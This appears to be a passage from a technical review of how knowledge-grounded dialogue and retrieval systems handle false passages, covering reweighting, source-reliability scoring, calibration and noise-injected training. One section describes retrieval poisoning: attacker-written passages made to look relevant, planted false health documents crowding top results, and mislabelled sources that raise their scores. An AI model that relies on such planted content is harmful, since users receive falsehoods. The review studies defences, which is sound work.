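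| System | False replies, seen | 95% interval | False replies, unseen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO-KAG | 4 of 103 | 1.5–9.6% | 10 of 104 | 5.3–16.8% |
| PLATO-KAG+ | 3 of 103 | 1.0–8.2% | 4 of 104 | 1.5–9.5% |
| KnowledGPT | 1 of 103 | 0.2–5.3% | 1 of 104 | 0.2–5.2% |

Posterior reweighting reduced the number of false replies by one on seen topics and by six on unseen topics. The intervals for unseen topics overlap a good deal. If both systems were equally prone to false statements and the annotators had rated separate sets of conversations, a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Across seen and unseen topics, there were 14 false replies without reweighting and 7 with it, a gap that would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

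The annotators probably rated both systems on the same conversations, in which case the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the errors overlapped. If all four of PLATO-KAG+'s false replies came in conversations where PLATO-KAG had also gone wrong, the new system corrected six errors and introduced none. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If none of the errors overlapped, it corrected ten and introduced four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Li and colleagues did not publish the overlap. The result is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance.

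Disagreement between annotators adds further uncertainty. Their kappa was only 0.415 for the reply ratings, compared with 0.698 for generated knowledge. Li and colleagues report a single kappa for all the reply ratings, so we don't know how well the annotators agreed on false statements alone. With three annotators, one changed vote can reverse a majority verdict, and a few reversals would noticeably change a gap of six replies.

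KnowledGPT had the fewest false replies, even though it uses neither technique. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 that learns by trial and error which retrieved sentences to use. On unseen topics, it gave 1 false reply while PLATO-KAG gave 10, a difference that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time by the same statistical test. Its advantage over PLATO-KAG+ is too small to mean much.

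KnowledGPT may have done well because it copies from its source. In the dog example, its reply repeats a long encyclopedia-style sentence and breaks off in the middle. Copying from Wikipedia is a good way to avoid false statements when Wikipedia is right, but a system that copies would also repeat false statements from a planted passage. A low rate of false statements on this test therefore doesn't show that a system can cope with false knowledge.

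### Less interesting replies on unseen topics

The annotators also scored each reply from 0 to 2 for coherence, informativeness and engagingness. Coherence measures how well the reply agrees with the dialogue history. Generic replies score low on informativeness, and engagingness measures how willing the annotator would be to continue the conversation.

| Rating | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
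| Coherence | 1.48 → 1.50 | 1.43 → 1.26 |
| Informativeness | 1.17 → 1.18 | 1.20 → 1.02 |
| Engagingness | 1.28 → 1.27 | 1.20 → 1.01 |

On seen topics, these differences total one or two points across 103 replies. On unseen topics, each of the three ratings fell by a total of 18 to 20 points across 104 replies, equivalent to nearly one reply in five losing a point on each scale.

Li and colleagues think the drop occurred because using more knowledge reduced hallucination but made the replies less interesting, and they cite Huang and colleagues for the same effect. That could explain the lower engagingness, but it doesn't fit well with the fall in informativeness, since replies with more facts should seem less generic. Knowledge F1 also rose by 0.007 on seen topics, compared with 0.010 on unseen ones, but ratings on seen topics hardly moved.

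Another possibility is that PLATO-KAG+ made fewer false claims on unseen topics because it made fewer claims. In one sample conversation, the human says hunters used a breed of dog to get rabbits out of their holes. PLATO-KAG+ replies that it thought the dogs were only for hunting, "but I guess they were used for other things too." The reply makes almost no factual claim, so little in it could be marked false. Counting the claims in each reply, not just the replies that contain a false one, would show whether this explains the fall from ten to four.

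### Tests that Li and colleagues did not run

The experiments did not include any statements known to be false. No one added a false passage and measured how much weight it received or how often its content appeared in the reply, although the husky example from Adolphs and colleagues had already shown how to do this.

Li and colleagues also did not trace false replies to their source. One sample conversation suggests why that matters. A person who wants a toy poodle asks how big they get, shortly after learning that toy poodles won Best in Show at Crufts, a British dog show, in 1966 and 1982. PLATO-KAG+ answers that they are medium sized and "achieved the award in 1955, 1985, 2002 and 2014." Standard poodles won in those years. The system probably applied a true sentence about standard poodles to toy ones. Reweighting would not prevent that mistake, because the passage was correct. Li and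 colleagues include the reply among examples they consider more interesting than those of other systems.

The ablation leaves three gaps:

- It never tests reweighting without noise-injected training.
- It treats reweighting as a single step, so the effect of similarity to g can't be separated from the effect of the Bayes step with its trial replies.
- It includes no human ratings for the system with only noise-injected training, so reweighting may have had nothing to do with the fall in false replies.

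Anyone with the released model could fill the second gap with fairly little effort. The code has separate settings to turn off the generated sentence, turn off the Bayes step, and give every surviving candidate equal weight. Testing equal weights would be useful because the published settings already flatten the weights considerably. If equal weights produced similar replies, calculating the weights would be contributing very little.

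Li and colleagues never tested whether giving g directly to the generator is as risky as they feared. In human ratings on Wizard of Wikipedia, Adolphs and colleagues found that K2R, which works this way, was about as consistent and knowledgeable as a system that retrieved passages from Wikipedia.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, ran a closer comparison with newer models. They took 500 examples from the Wizard of Wikipedia test set and got knowledge from either a retriever called DPR or a language model. The language model LLaMA then wrote each reply, and an automatic checker compared it with evidence from Wikipedia. Replies scored 61.5% for factuality with retrieved passages. When models generated the knowledge without worked examples, replies scored 63.5% with knowledge from LLaMA, 59.8% with ChatGPT and 57.0% with FLAN-T5.

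Direct use of generated knowledge therefore did no obvious harm when the better models wrote it, though retrieval was a weak baseline. DPR was trained on question-answering data, and by the study's own measure its passages helped with dialogue no more than random ones did. Chen, Deng and colleagues also found that less factual generated knowledge tended to go with less factual replies, with a correlation of 0.24, compared with −0.01 for retrieved passages. The link is weak, but it suggests that errors in g sometimes contaminate the reply.

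### Stated limitations and later use

Li and colleagues acknowledge that training the knowledge writer requires data labeled by well-educated annotators. They call their way of using generated knowledge "still primitive" and note that they used only one generated sentence per turn. They don't resolve how to reduce hallucinations without making replies too dull. They also say nobody knows how much large models understand the facts they produce, or how that understanding relates to hallucination.

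The paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2022. Li and colleagues released their code, the trained model and the generated sentences, and the repository became read-only in January 2024. Nobody appears to have published a replication, and no later system seems to have adopted the weighting. Chen, Deng and colleagues cite the paper for its use of generated knowledge and its human evaluation. They built their own automatic checks partly because human evaluation is slow and hard to reproduce.

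## Which falsehoods can a weighting scheme catch?

None of the three scores that Li and colleagues combine in posterior reweighting measures truth, but any of them could help if false passages tended to score lower than true ones. Relevance is little help, because a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. The generator's confidence might fall when a passage makes an unusual claim, but it can stay high when the passage repeats a popular myth. Agreement with the generated sentence g is the most promising score, though whether it works depends on the kind of error.

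### When the other source contradicts the error

The best case for posterior reweighting is an isolated error, such as a wrong date that appears on only one web page. The mistake probably wasn't in the training data of the model that generates g, so g is likely to contradict it, and the false passage should lose weight. In the husky example, though, reweighting only cut the false passage's weight from 0.42 to 0.33.

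The formula may also miss a single wrong date. The encoder turns each sentence into one list of numbers, and two sentences that differ only in a date will probably get very similar lists. The score should work better against a passage with entirely different content, such as the one about Starbucks.

### When both sources share the error

Agreement between a passage and the model is weaker evidence when both draw on the same sources. Web pages repeat myths, and language models learn from web pages. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that models train on large collections of historical text, so an outdated passage may also match what the model learned. For example, an old page that lists Thierry Henry as Monaco's manager could easily match the knowledge of a model trained while he held the job.

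A short calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are invented, although the 10% error rate is close to the share of generated sentences that Li and colleagues' annotators refuted. Suppose a retrieved passage and g both answer the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and only one wrong answer is in circulation. Before anyone looks at g, the odds that the passage is right are 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies those odds by

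P(g agrees | passage true) / P(g agrees | passage false)

If the errors are independent, g agrees with a true passage 90% of the time and with a false one 10% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the passage is true by 9, raising them to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

Now suppose g repeats the passage's error half the time. Both sources are then wrong in 5% of cases, each is wrong alone in another 5%, and both are right in the remaining 85%. So g agrees with a true passage 0.85/0.90 = 94.4% of the time and with a false one 50% of the time. The ratio of these rates falls to 1.9, and agreement raises the odds that the passage is true only to 17 to 1.

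| Chance that g repeats the error when the passage is wrong | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Chance that the passage is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 9.0 | 98.8% |
| 30% | 3.1 | 96.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 94.4% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 90.0% |

The chance that an agreed answer is false rises from 1.2% in the first row to 5.6% in the third. In the last row, g always repeats the error, so agreement adds no information.

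Some topics will have much higher error rates than average. If a myth is so common that each source is wrong 60% of the time, two sources will agree on the myth more often than on the truth, even when their errors are independent. Their agreement therefore lowers the chance that the passage is right from 40% to 31%.

Posterior reweighting multiplies the weights the same way in all these cases. Dividing by α weakens the effect of agreement, which is a sensible precaution when errors overlap, but α is the same for every topic.

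Consulting more sources doesn't remove the difficulty. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, rate each retrieved passage by how close it is to the others. They assume that an unseen true document lies near most of the pool, and estimate how far passage i is from it by using two other passages, j and k:

distance of i from the truth = ½ [ d(i, j) + d(i, k) − d(j, k) ]

Here d is the squared distance between the lists of numbers that encode two passages. A passage's credibility is one divided by the result.

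Suppose two passages say huskies pull sleds and a third says they deliver coffee. The first two are 2 units apart, and the third is 6 units from each. The sled passages are then ½(2 + 6 − 6) = 1 unit from the supposed truth, and the coffee passage is ½(6 + 6 − 2) = 5 units away, so their credibility scores are 1, 1 and 0.2. If two passages instead repeat the coffee story and only one mentions sleds, the same arithmetic gives the true passage a score of 0.2.

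Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reward falsehoods when more than half of the pool is unreliable, but they cite earlier research suggesting that this is rare. The scores often helped in ordinary question answering. Adding them to the prompts of Mistral-7B, a small open model, raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 59.7% to 64.3%. But the same approach lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages.

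### When no passage is true

Sometimes the search returns nothing true on the subject. The weights in posterior reweighting must still sum to one, so some sentence always gets the highest weight. Removing the true sentence from the husky example, with every other number unchanged, raises the false sentence's weight from 0.33 to 0.79.

The softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which might reveal that the whole pool matches poorly. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a pool of poor matches can produce exactly the same weights as a pool of good ones.

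A designer could add a "no knowledge" option with its own score, which a passage would have to beat. This would suit conversation, since the human wizards in Wizard of Wikipedia sometimes replied without using any of the sentences they were shown. But if the score measures relevance, the option would exclude only irrelevant passages, and a false passage that is on topic would still outscore it.

### When someone writes a passage to look relevant

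An attacker chooses the passage's wording and can therefore influence any score that depends on wording. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives some idea of how well this works. Its purpose-built collection contained 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims and closely matched the subjects of the test questions. A search by similarity alone put at least one of these ten among the top five results for nine of the ten questions, and together they took 16 of the 50 places.

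In posterior reweighting, such a passage could score well on both relevance and generator confidence. The attacker doesn't write g, so g could still expose the falsehood, but only if the model behind it has learned the truth. Several planted passages that agree with one another could also mislead a method that relies on consensus, such as CrEst.

### Weighting passages by their source

A passage's source is harder for an attacker to control than its wording. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiplied each document's similarity score by a fixed weight for its type of source, set by hand. The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

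The share of top-five results relevant to the question rose from 48% to 72%, but false documents still took 14 of the 50 places, down from 16. On two questions they took more places than before. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the new weights pushed down honest documents from low-rated sources, which let false ones move up. With ten questions and no significance test, these figures are only a rough guide.

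The test was also fairly easy, because every false document was accurately labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. Relabelling an AI-generated document as peer-reviewed would more than triple its score, from 0.30 to 0.95 times its similarity. When the researchers gave false documents better labels, the weighting was less effective at keeping them out.

A system can also estimate reliability from a source's record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this in several steps:

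1. The system answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents.
2. It takes a vote on each question, with equal weights at first.
3. It scores each source by how often its answers match the winner.
4. It gives sources with better scores more weight and votes again, until the weights settle.

When a system consults N sources, a source with estimated reliability w gets a voting weight of Nw − 1. In one example, the system consults six sources about when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Three give no answer, two say November 2018, and one correctly says November 2017. If all votes counted equally, 2018 would win. But the two wrong sources have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, while the correct one has 0.89. Their weights are 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so 2017 wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

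Hwang and colleagues also tested nine simulated sources, each either 10% or 90% reliable. Equal voting deteriorated sharply once more than four sources were unreliable, while weighted voting deteriorated much less. But weighted voting starts with an equal vote, so if most sources repeat the same falsehoods, those falsehoods win the first round and the system rates their sources as reliable. The method should cope better when most sources are unreliable but their falsehoods differ.

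Hwang and colleagues tested the method on real claims by comparing them with Google News results. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had found 16.5% of one politician's claims to be true, and the system estimated 17.5%. For an X account that posts breaking news, the true figure was 73.8% and the estimate was 66.0%. The account was harder to judge because recent events had less coverage.

Even an accurate estimate describes the whole source, so it will be wrong about exceptions. The politician's 64 true claims out of 388 would get the same low weight as the false ones. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reliable source may suddenly spread falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks its account. The old estimate would then give those falsehoods extra weight until the next update. They add that specialised topics are difficult because there are few other sources to compare.

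### Getting the model to use the score

A language model may ignore a reliability score that appears in its prompt. Pan and colleagues labelled each passage as high, medium or low credibility, scored 3, 2 or 1. The label starts with the passage's relevance R, falls as the time T between publication and question grows, and cannot exceed the rating S of the source:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S )

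If the threshold is one month, a highly relevant article from a good source drops from 3 to 2 after a month and to 1 after two.

Their hardest test contains 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. In its most polluted version, language models had written three quarters of the supplied articles to support wrong answers. Mistral-7B answered 20.4% of these questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the labels to its prompt raised this to 31.5%. A version that Pan and colleagues fine-tuned on answers that explained how to use the labels scored 61.3%.

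Some of that gain may have come from extra training in answering questions. A different model, LLaMA-2-7B, scored about 18% before fine-tuning, at least 33% after fine-tuning without labels, and 44% after fine-tuning with labels.

The labels in this test were also unusually accurate, because Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake and gave all of them a low source rating. The results therefore show that a model can learn to follow accurate labels, but that it still gets 39% of questions wrong with them. Less accurate labels can make performance much worse. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several passages, their fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B scored 62.6% when the labels correctly identified the supporting passages and 34.0% when the labels came from an automatic retriever.

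Deleting passages with low labels is simpler, but the results were mixed. When the problem was outdated or irrelevant news, Mistral-7B scored 80.0% after deletion and 67.9% with labels. On the fake-news questions, it scored 22.3% after deletion and 31.5% with labels. Deletion should have removed every fake article, so its lower score there is surprising. It probably removed many real articles too, because low relevance alone is enough for a low label.

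Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, build the scores into the model's attention, the calculation that sets how much each part of the input influences the next word. Ordinary attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, QKᵀ/√d, and a softmax turns these scores into weights. OpenDecoder multiplies them by a quality score S first:

weights = softmax( S · QKᵀ / √d )

Tokens in the question and instructions get a quality score of 1. Each passage's score combines the search engine's similarity score, the judgment of a language model that ranks passages, and a prediction of how well the search worked. The similarity score has twice the weight of each of the other two. The system then divides every passage's score by the highest score in the pool.

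Halving an attention score of 2 gives 1, which reduces a token's influence, but halving −2 gives −1, which increases it. So multiplication doesn't reliably suppress a bad passage on its own, and the model has to learn during fine-tuning how to use the scores.

Mo and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on five question sets. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. RbFT is a rival method that fine-tunes a model to recognise bad passages and extract useful information.

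| Passages supplied | Ordinary fine-tuning | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten search results | 28.2 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Five of the ten replaced by weaker or irrelevant passages | 28.1 | 28.7 | 30.8 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 20.7 | 21.9 | 23.9 |

OpenDecoder's lead over RbFT grew from 0.7 points to about 2 when the passages got worse. But these tests involved irrelevant passages, and OpenDecoder's signals measure relevance and search quality. A false passage on the right topic would probably score high, which could make the model rely on it more. Mo and colleagues note that other signals, such as reliability or authority, could replace these.

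Dividing by the highest score also brings back the problem of a pool with no true passage. Even a poor passage gets a score of 1, the same as the question itself, if it is the best in the pool.

### Confidence, and declining to use a passage

When no passage is trustworthy, it may be safest to use none of them. To do that, a system needs to recognise when its answer is likely to be wrong. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for an answer and a percentage confidence in it.

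The metric was expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right half the time has an ECE of 0.4.

With passages from an ordinary search, each model's average ECE was above 0.4. In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a correct passage and then added two passages that supported a wrong answer. ECE rose by about a third, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed. When the two added passages were irrelevant instead, the models became more confident.

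Liu and colleagues wrote three rules in response. A model should answer from memory if the passages contradict each other, ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from memory if no passage helps. To teach the rules, they had each model write several responses to HotpotQA questions. In each response, the model judged every passage before giving an answer and a confidence level. They then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 responses in which the judgments were correct, the reasoning followed the rules, and the stated confidence best matched whether the answer was right.

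The table gives the average ECE across four sets of questions with a mixture of good and bad passages.

| Model | Original | Rules in the prompt | After NOVA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 |

Training helped every model, although for Llama, just stating the rules in the prompt achieved about two thirds of the improvement. Liu and colleagues cite an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 as unsatisfactory, and all four models remained above that level here. Llama did better with passages from a real search, where its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193.

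The rule that a model should answer from memory when passages conflict works well only if the memory is right. If the model has learned the same myth that a false passage repeats, a true passage creates a conflict, and the rule makes the model answer with the myth. Liu and colleagues say the rule is meant to prevent overconfidence and may not correct the answer.

The models were also never trained on a pool whose only answer was false, because every training pool contained either a correct passage or no answer. Such a pool has no conflicting answers to signal the error, so a model may accept the false answer with high confidence.

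Better calibration would make it easier to decide when to abstain. Suppose a false reply does four times as much harm as a true reply does good. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile only when p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8. A model with 85% confidence would therefore answer. But if it is overconfident by 0.27, about the ECE of the two best-calibrated models in the table, its real chance of being right is 58%, and it should have abstained.

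Hwang and colleagues' system replaces a source's answer with "I don't know" if the source's own documents don't support it, and leaves that source out of the vote. This removes guesses from sources that have nothing on the subject. It can't remove a falsehood stated clearly in the source's documents, because the answer matches the text. Catching those falsehoods would take a detector trained to recognise false passages.

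## How are dialogue models trained on corrupted knowledge?

Reweighting changes which passage reaches the response generator, but the generator still tends to copy whatever it receives. Noise-injected training changes the generator itself. The developer replaces some of the knowledge sentences in the training examples with corrupted ones and keeps the human reply as the target. Copying then makes the model do worse on those examples, so it has to learn when to rely on the conversation instead.

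What a dialogue model learns from corrupted knowledge depends on what the developer corrupts. Four dialogue systems from 2021 to 2024 were each trained with a different part corrupted: the ranking of the passages, the knowledge sentence, the set of passages, or the names in the conversation. Their models, which had between about 350 million and 10 billion parameters, are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

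### Shuffling the ranking

Li and colleagues add noise to the selector's scores during training, which changes the order of the passages but not their text. In their baseline, the K passages that the selector kept included the human's choice in 90.3% of training turns but only 68.1% of test turns, so the generator had to work without that passage much more often in testing than in training. The noise lets weaker passages through, which gives the generator some practice with them.

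The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which has a single hump and a long tail on the right. To draw a value G, the computer picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

G = −ln(−ln U)

About 90% of draws fall between −1.1 and 3.0. Each candidate gets its own draw G, and the selector keeps the K candidates with the highest f + G.

For the three candidates in the earlier worked example about husky jobs, one possible set of draws looks like this:

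| Candidate | Score f | Random number U | Noise G | f + G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.19 | 1.81 |
| False | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.47 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

With K = 2, the selector now drops the true sentence. The noisy scores also determine the weights, so the false sentence gets 0.56 and the irrelevant one 0.44.

Any random noise would shuffle the ranking, but Gumbel noise has a convenient property: each candidate's chance of coming first equals its softmax weight. The chance that a candidate's noisy score falls below x is exp(−e^(f − x)). For candidate i to come first, its noisy score must take some value x while all the others fall below x. Combining these chances and adding up over every possible x gives

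P(i comes first) = ∫ e^(fᵢ − x) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx, where S = Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into

P(i comes first) = e^(fᵢ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−Su) du = e^(fᵢ) / S

This is the softmax formula, so adding the noise and taking the top score is the same as drawing one candidate at random according to the weights. In the husky example, the true sentence comes first 51% of the time, the false one 42% and the irrelevant one 7%. Without noise, the true sentence would come first every time.

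Keeping the top K noisy scores is like drawing K candidates without replacement. Kool, van Hoof and Welling described this in 2019 as the Gumbel top-K trick. For K = 2, the true sentence drops out if the false sentence comes first and the irrelevant one second, which has a probability of 0.419 × 0.069 / (0.512 + 0.069) = 0.050. It also drops out if they come in the opposite order, which has a probability of 0.069 × 0.419 / (0.512 + 0.419) = 0.031. The total is about 8%.

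| Pair that reaches the generator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| True and false | 100% | 81% |
| True and irrelevant | 0% | 11% |
| False and irrelevant | 0% | 8% |

The noise shuffles candidates less when their scores are further apart. If one candidate leads another by one point, the noise reverses their order 27% of the time. If it leads by five points, this happens 0.7% of the time. Li and colleagues fixed the scale of the noise at 1, so the noise would have less effect if the selector's scores spread out during training.

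It is also unclear whether this training teaches the generator to assign low probabilities when a passage is unsuitable, as posterior reweighting requires. The training objective raises the probability of the human reply under every passage that gets through, including unsuitable ones, and never directly lowers it.

The noise could still help indirectly. When the passage is unhelpful, many different replies are possible, and a generator that has learned this will spread its probability across them. Its trial reply would then have a lower average token probability, which the reweighting formula uses. The ablation doesn't test this because it measures only word overlap.

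The noise mostly promotes true sentences that the human didn't use, so the generator trains on very few false ones.

### Replacing the knowledge sentence

Adolphs and colleagues had tried a harsher kind of corruption a year earlier. Standard K2R learned to write replies from correct sentences only. For a second version, they often replaced the correct sentence with a random one and added a number to the input to indicate how likely the sentence was to be correct. Each training example went through four steps:

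1. Draw a number p at random between 0 and 1.
2. With probability 1 − p, replace the correct sentence with a randomly chosen wrong one.
3. Round 10p to a whole number and add it to the input.
4. Train the model to produce the human reply as usual.

After training, an operator sets the number by hand, like a dial. At 10, the model should use the supplied sentence, and at 0 it may ignore it. In training, the sentence was correct about 97.5% of the time at a setting of 10, half the time at 5, and 2.5% of the time at 0. (An appendix on a second dataset gives the probability of replacement as p instead of 1 − p. This is probably a slip, since it would make the dial run backwards.)

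As an invented example, suppose a particular word from the supplied sentence comes next in the human reply 60% of the time if the sentence is correct, but 2% of the time if it is random. At a setting of 6, a model that can't distinguish correct sentences from random ones should give the word a probability of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 2% = 36.8%. At a setting of 0, it should give the word only about 3.5%, so it would almost stop copying from the sentence.

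The table shows the results on Wizard of Wikipedia. Overlap is the F1 score, out of 100, between the reply and the sentence the model received.

| Dial setting | Overlap with K2R's predicted sentence | Overlap with the correct sentence, when supplied | Perplexity with the predicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.9 | 30.3 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 47.8 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 64.2 | 56.8 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 14.3 |
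| Standard K2R, no dial | 76.4 | 68.6 | 17.9 |

The training reduced overconfidence. At every setting, the version with the dial had a perplexity below 14.7, the score of the same model with no knowledge, so by this measure unreliable knowledge was now better than none.

The model also seems to have learned to recognise some sentences that suited the conversation. At a setting of 0, its overlap with the correct sentence was 30.3, compared with 17.4 for the model that never saw the sentence. A model that couldn't tell correct sentences from random ones should have scored close to 17.4.

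Adolphs and colleagues found a similar pattern in a fantasy game, where the "knowledge" was a short phrase. At a setting of 0, the phrase appeared in 79.0% of replies if it came from the human reply, but in 59.5% if another model had predicted it. At a setting of 10, it appeared in about 99% of replies either way. The lower setting made the model more selective, although a wrongly predicted phrase in this test usually differed from the human's choice without being false.

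On Wizard of Wikipedia, turning the dial down reduced the use of good knowledge at least as much as bad. Moving it from 10 to 0 halved the overlap with correct sentences, from 60.6 to 30.3, and cut the overlap with predicted sentences by 43%. The operator would need to know which sentences to distrust to block a falsehood without losing useful facts.

Adolphs and colleagues also found that standard K2R, without the dial, reduced hallucination. Annotators checked 100 turns on unseen topics and found hallucinations in 7% of K2R's replies, compared with 16% for a system that retrieved passages and wrote the reply in one step. Both parts of K2R were trained on correct knowledge, so the reduction probably came from dividing the work into two steps. The paper reports no human ratings for the version with the dial, so the evidence for that version is limited to word overlap and perplexity.

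### Adding unhelpful passages

A system that searches the web at every turn often gets a passage it doesn't need. *GLM-Dialog* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese dialogue model with 10 billion parameters that is trained for this situation. In the paper's example conversation about the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the search returns an explanation of the word "hello" when the user says hello, and a passage on Victor Hugo when the user asks about the Hugo Award.

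Zhang and colleagues created training examples with the same fault by using software that matches words in a conversation to encyclopedia entries. They took unhelpful passages from the low-confidence matches. They took useful passages from existing datasets and, for 800,000 conversations from an online chatbot, from Wikipedia entries for the people and things mentioned. They gave each passage a label l, which was 1 if the passage was useful and 0 if it wasn't.

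Their definition of an unhelpful passage includes one that is "even incorrect", but this method rarely produces one, because an encyclopedia entry on the wrong Hugo is still accurate.

The model learned to write the human reply and predict the labels at the same time. A small extra network reads the model's internal summary of the conversation and passages, then estimates the probability cᵢ that passage i is useful. The usual training objective for such a classifier, binary cross-entropy, maximises

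Σᵢ [ lᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − lᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ) ]

An estimate of 0.9 contributes −0.11 if the passage is useful and −2.30 if it is not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The published formula includes only the term for useful passages. Without the other term, a classifier could get a perfect score by approving every passage, so the omission is presumably a misprint. The reply and label objectives have equal weight.

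When the system is in use, the generator receives the top search result at every turn, unfiltered by the classifier, and has to ignore any result that doesn't help. Learning to predict the labels is meant to also teach the generator to recognise unhelpful passages.

Zhang and colleagues then did one round of further data collection and training. They let people chat with the model, kept conversations whose passages the classifier rated highly, checked them by hand, and trained on the good ones.

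Annotators rated replies from five versions of the model in the same 100 conversations to find out what each step contributed. A reply scored 1 if it contained a factual error and 0 if it didn't.

| Version | Average hallucination score |
|---|---|
| No training with outside knowledge | 0.293 |
| Training with knowledge, but none added to the chatbot conversations | 0.223 |
| Knowledge added to those conversations, no classifier | 0.167 |
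| Classifier added | 0.137 |
| New conversations added | 0.107 |

The classifier and the new conversations each lowered the score by 0.03, or about three replies in 100. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The new conversations were also hand-checked, so the improvement from adding them may reflect better data rather than better handling of noise. None of these versions removed only the unhelpful passages, so the effect of those passages alone is unknown.

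The scoring also counted a reply as hallucinated if it was both incoherent and uninformative, even if it made no false claim. Coherence improved at each step as hallucination fell, so better coherence could account for part of the fall.

Zhang and colleagues found that judging passages inside the model worked better than using a separate filter. When a separate classifier decided, before any search, whether a turn needed knowledge, the hallucination score was 0.217, about twice that of the full system. They explain that the classifier withheld knowledge from some turns that needed it.

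Even the full GLM-Dialog system hallucinated more than PLATO-2, a model of similar size that used no search results. When people chatted with the two models, GLM-Dialog's hallucination score was 0.134 on factual topics and 0.127 in small talk, compared with 0.129 and 0.068 for PLATO-2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages were not relevant enough. Another possible reason is that GLM-Dialog's replies contained more information, especially on factual topics, and so made more claims that could be wrong.

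The sample replies show that this training helped the model ignore an unhelpful passage but did not prepare it to question a weak estimate. When a user asked for good anime other than *Naruto*, the search returned a passage praising *Naruto*, but the model ignored it and named two other series. When a user asked how much the mobile game *Honor of Kings* earned, the search returned an answer from a question-and-answer site, whose writer had multiplied an estimate of one day's takings by 365 to get 39.4 billion yuan. The model replied that, according to a friend, the game had earned that much last year. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of helpful knowledge, but although the passage was relevant, its estimate was weak.

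### Changing the names

In *Improving the Robustness of Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue via Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) automatically turn true statements into plausible falsehoods by swapping one name for another. Their system, EnCo, uses a knowledge graph, a collection of three-part facts such as (*Titanic*, director, James Cameron).

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar lists of numbers to inputs with the same meaning and different lists to inputs with different meanings. For each training conversation, Wang and colleagues made five copies with the same meaning and five with a different meaning.

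The copies with the same meaning, called positives, are paraphrases that keep all names the same. Up to 15% of the facts are also missing from the graph, to imitate incomplete knowledge.

In the copies with a different meaning, called negatives, each name has a 30% chance of changing. Of the changes, 80% substitute a name of the same type, 10% substitute a name of another type, and 10% delete the name. A same-type substitution might turn "I loved James Cameron's *Titanic*" into "I loved Steven Spielberg's *Titanic*". A conversation with five names has about a 75% chance of getting at least one same-type substitution and a 17% chance of getting no change. Unless the software tried again, a copy with no change would be labeled a negative even though its meaning was the same.

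Wang and colleagues make the same change in the graph, so the fact becomes (*Titanic*, director, Steven Spielberg). They do this so that the model can't identify a negative just by checking whether the conversation and the graph disagree. But when a real graph contains an error, a disagreement with the conversation may be the best available clue, and this design gives the model no practice in using it.

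If H, H⁺ and H⁻ are the encodings of the original conversation, a positive and a negative, the contrastive loss for each pair is

−ln [ exp(H · H⁺) / ( exp(H · H⁺) + exp(H · H⁻) ) ]

If the original's similarity score is 3 with the paraphrase and 2 with the altered copy, the loss is 0.31. If training reduces the score with the altered copy to 0, the loss falls to 0.05.

The loss rewards the encoder for distinguishing the two conversations, but nothing identifies the altered one as false. The loss would work the same way if the original had named Spielberg and the copy Cameron.

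The altered facts in the graph may not affect training at all. H, H⁺ and H⁻ encode only the conversation, because a separate part of the model handles the graph. The model also learns to write replies only from the originals and the positives. As the formulas stand, the false fact about *Titanic* enters neither part of the training objective, so the model is never trained to reply when its input includes a false fact.

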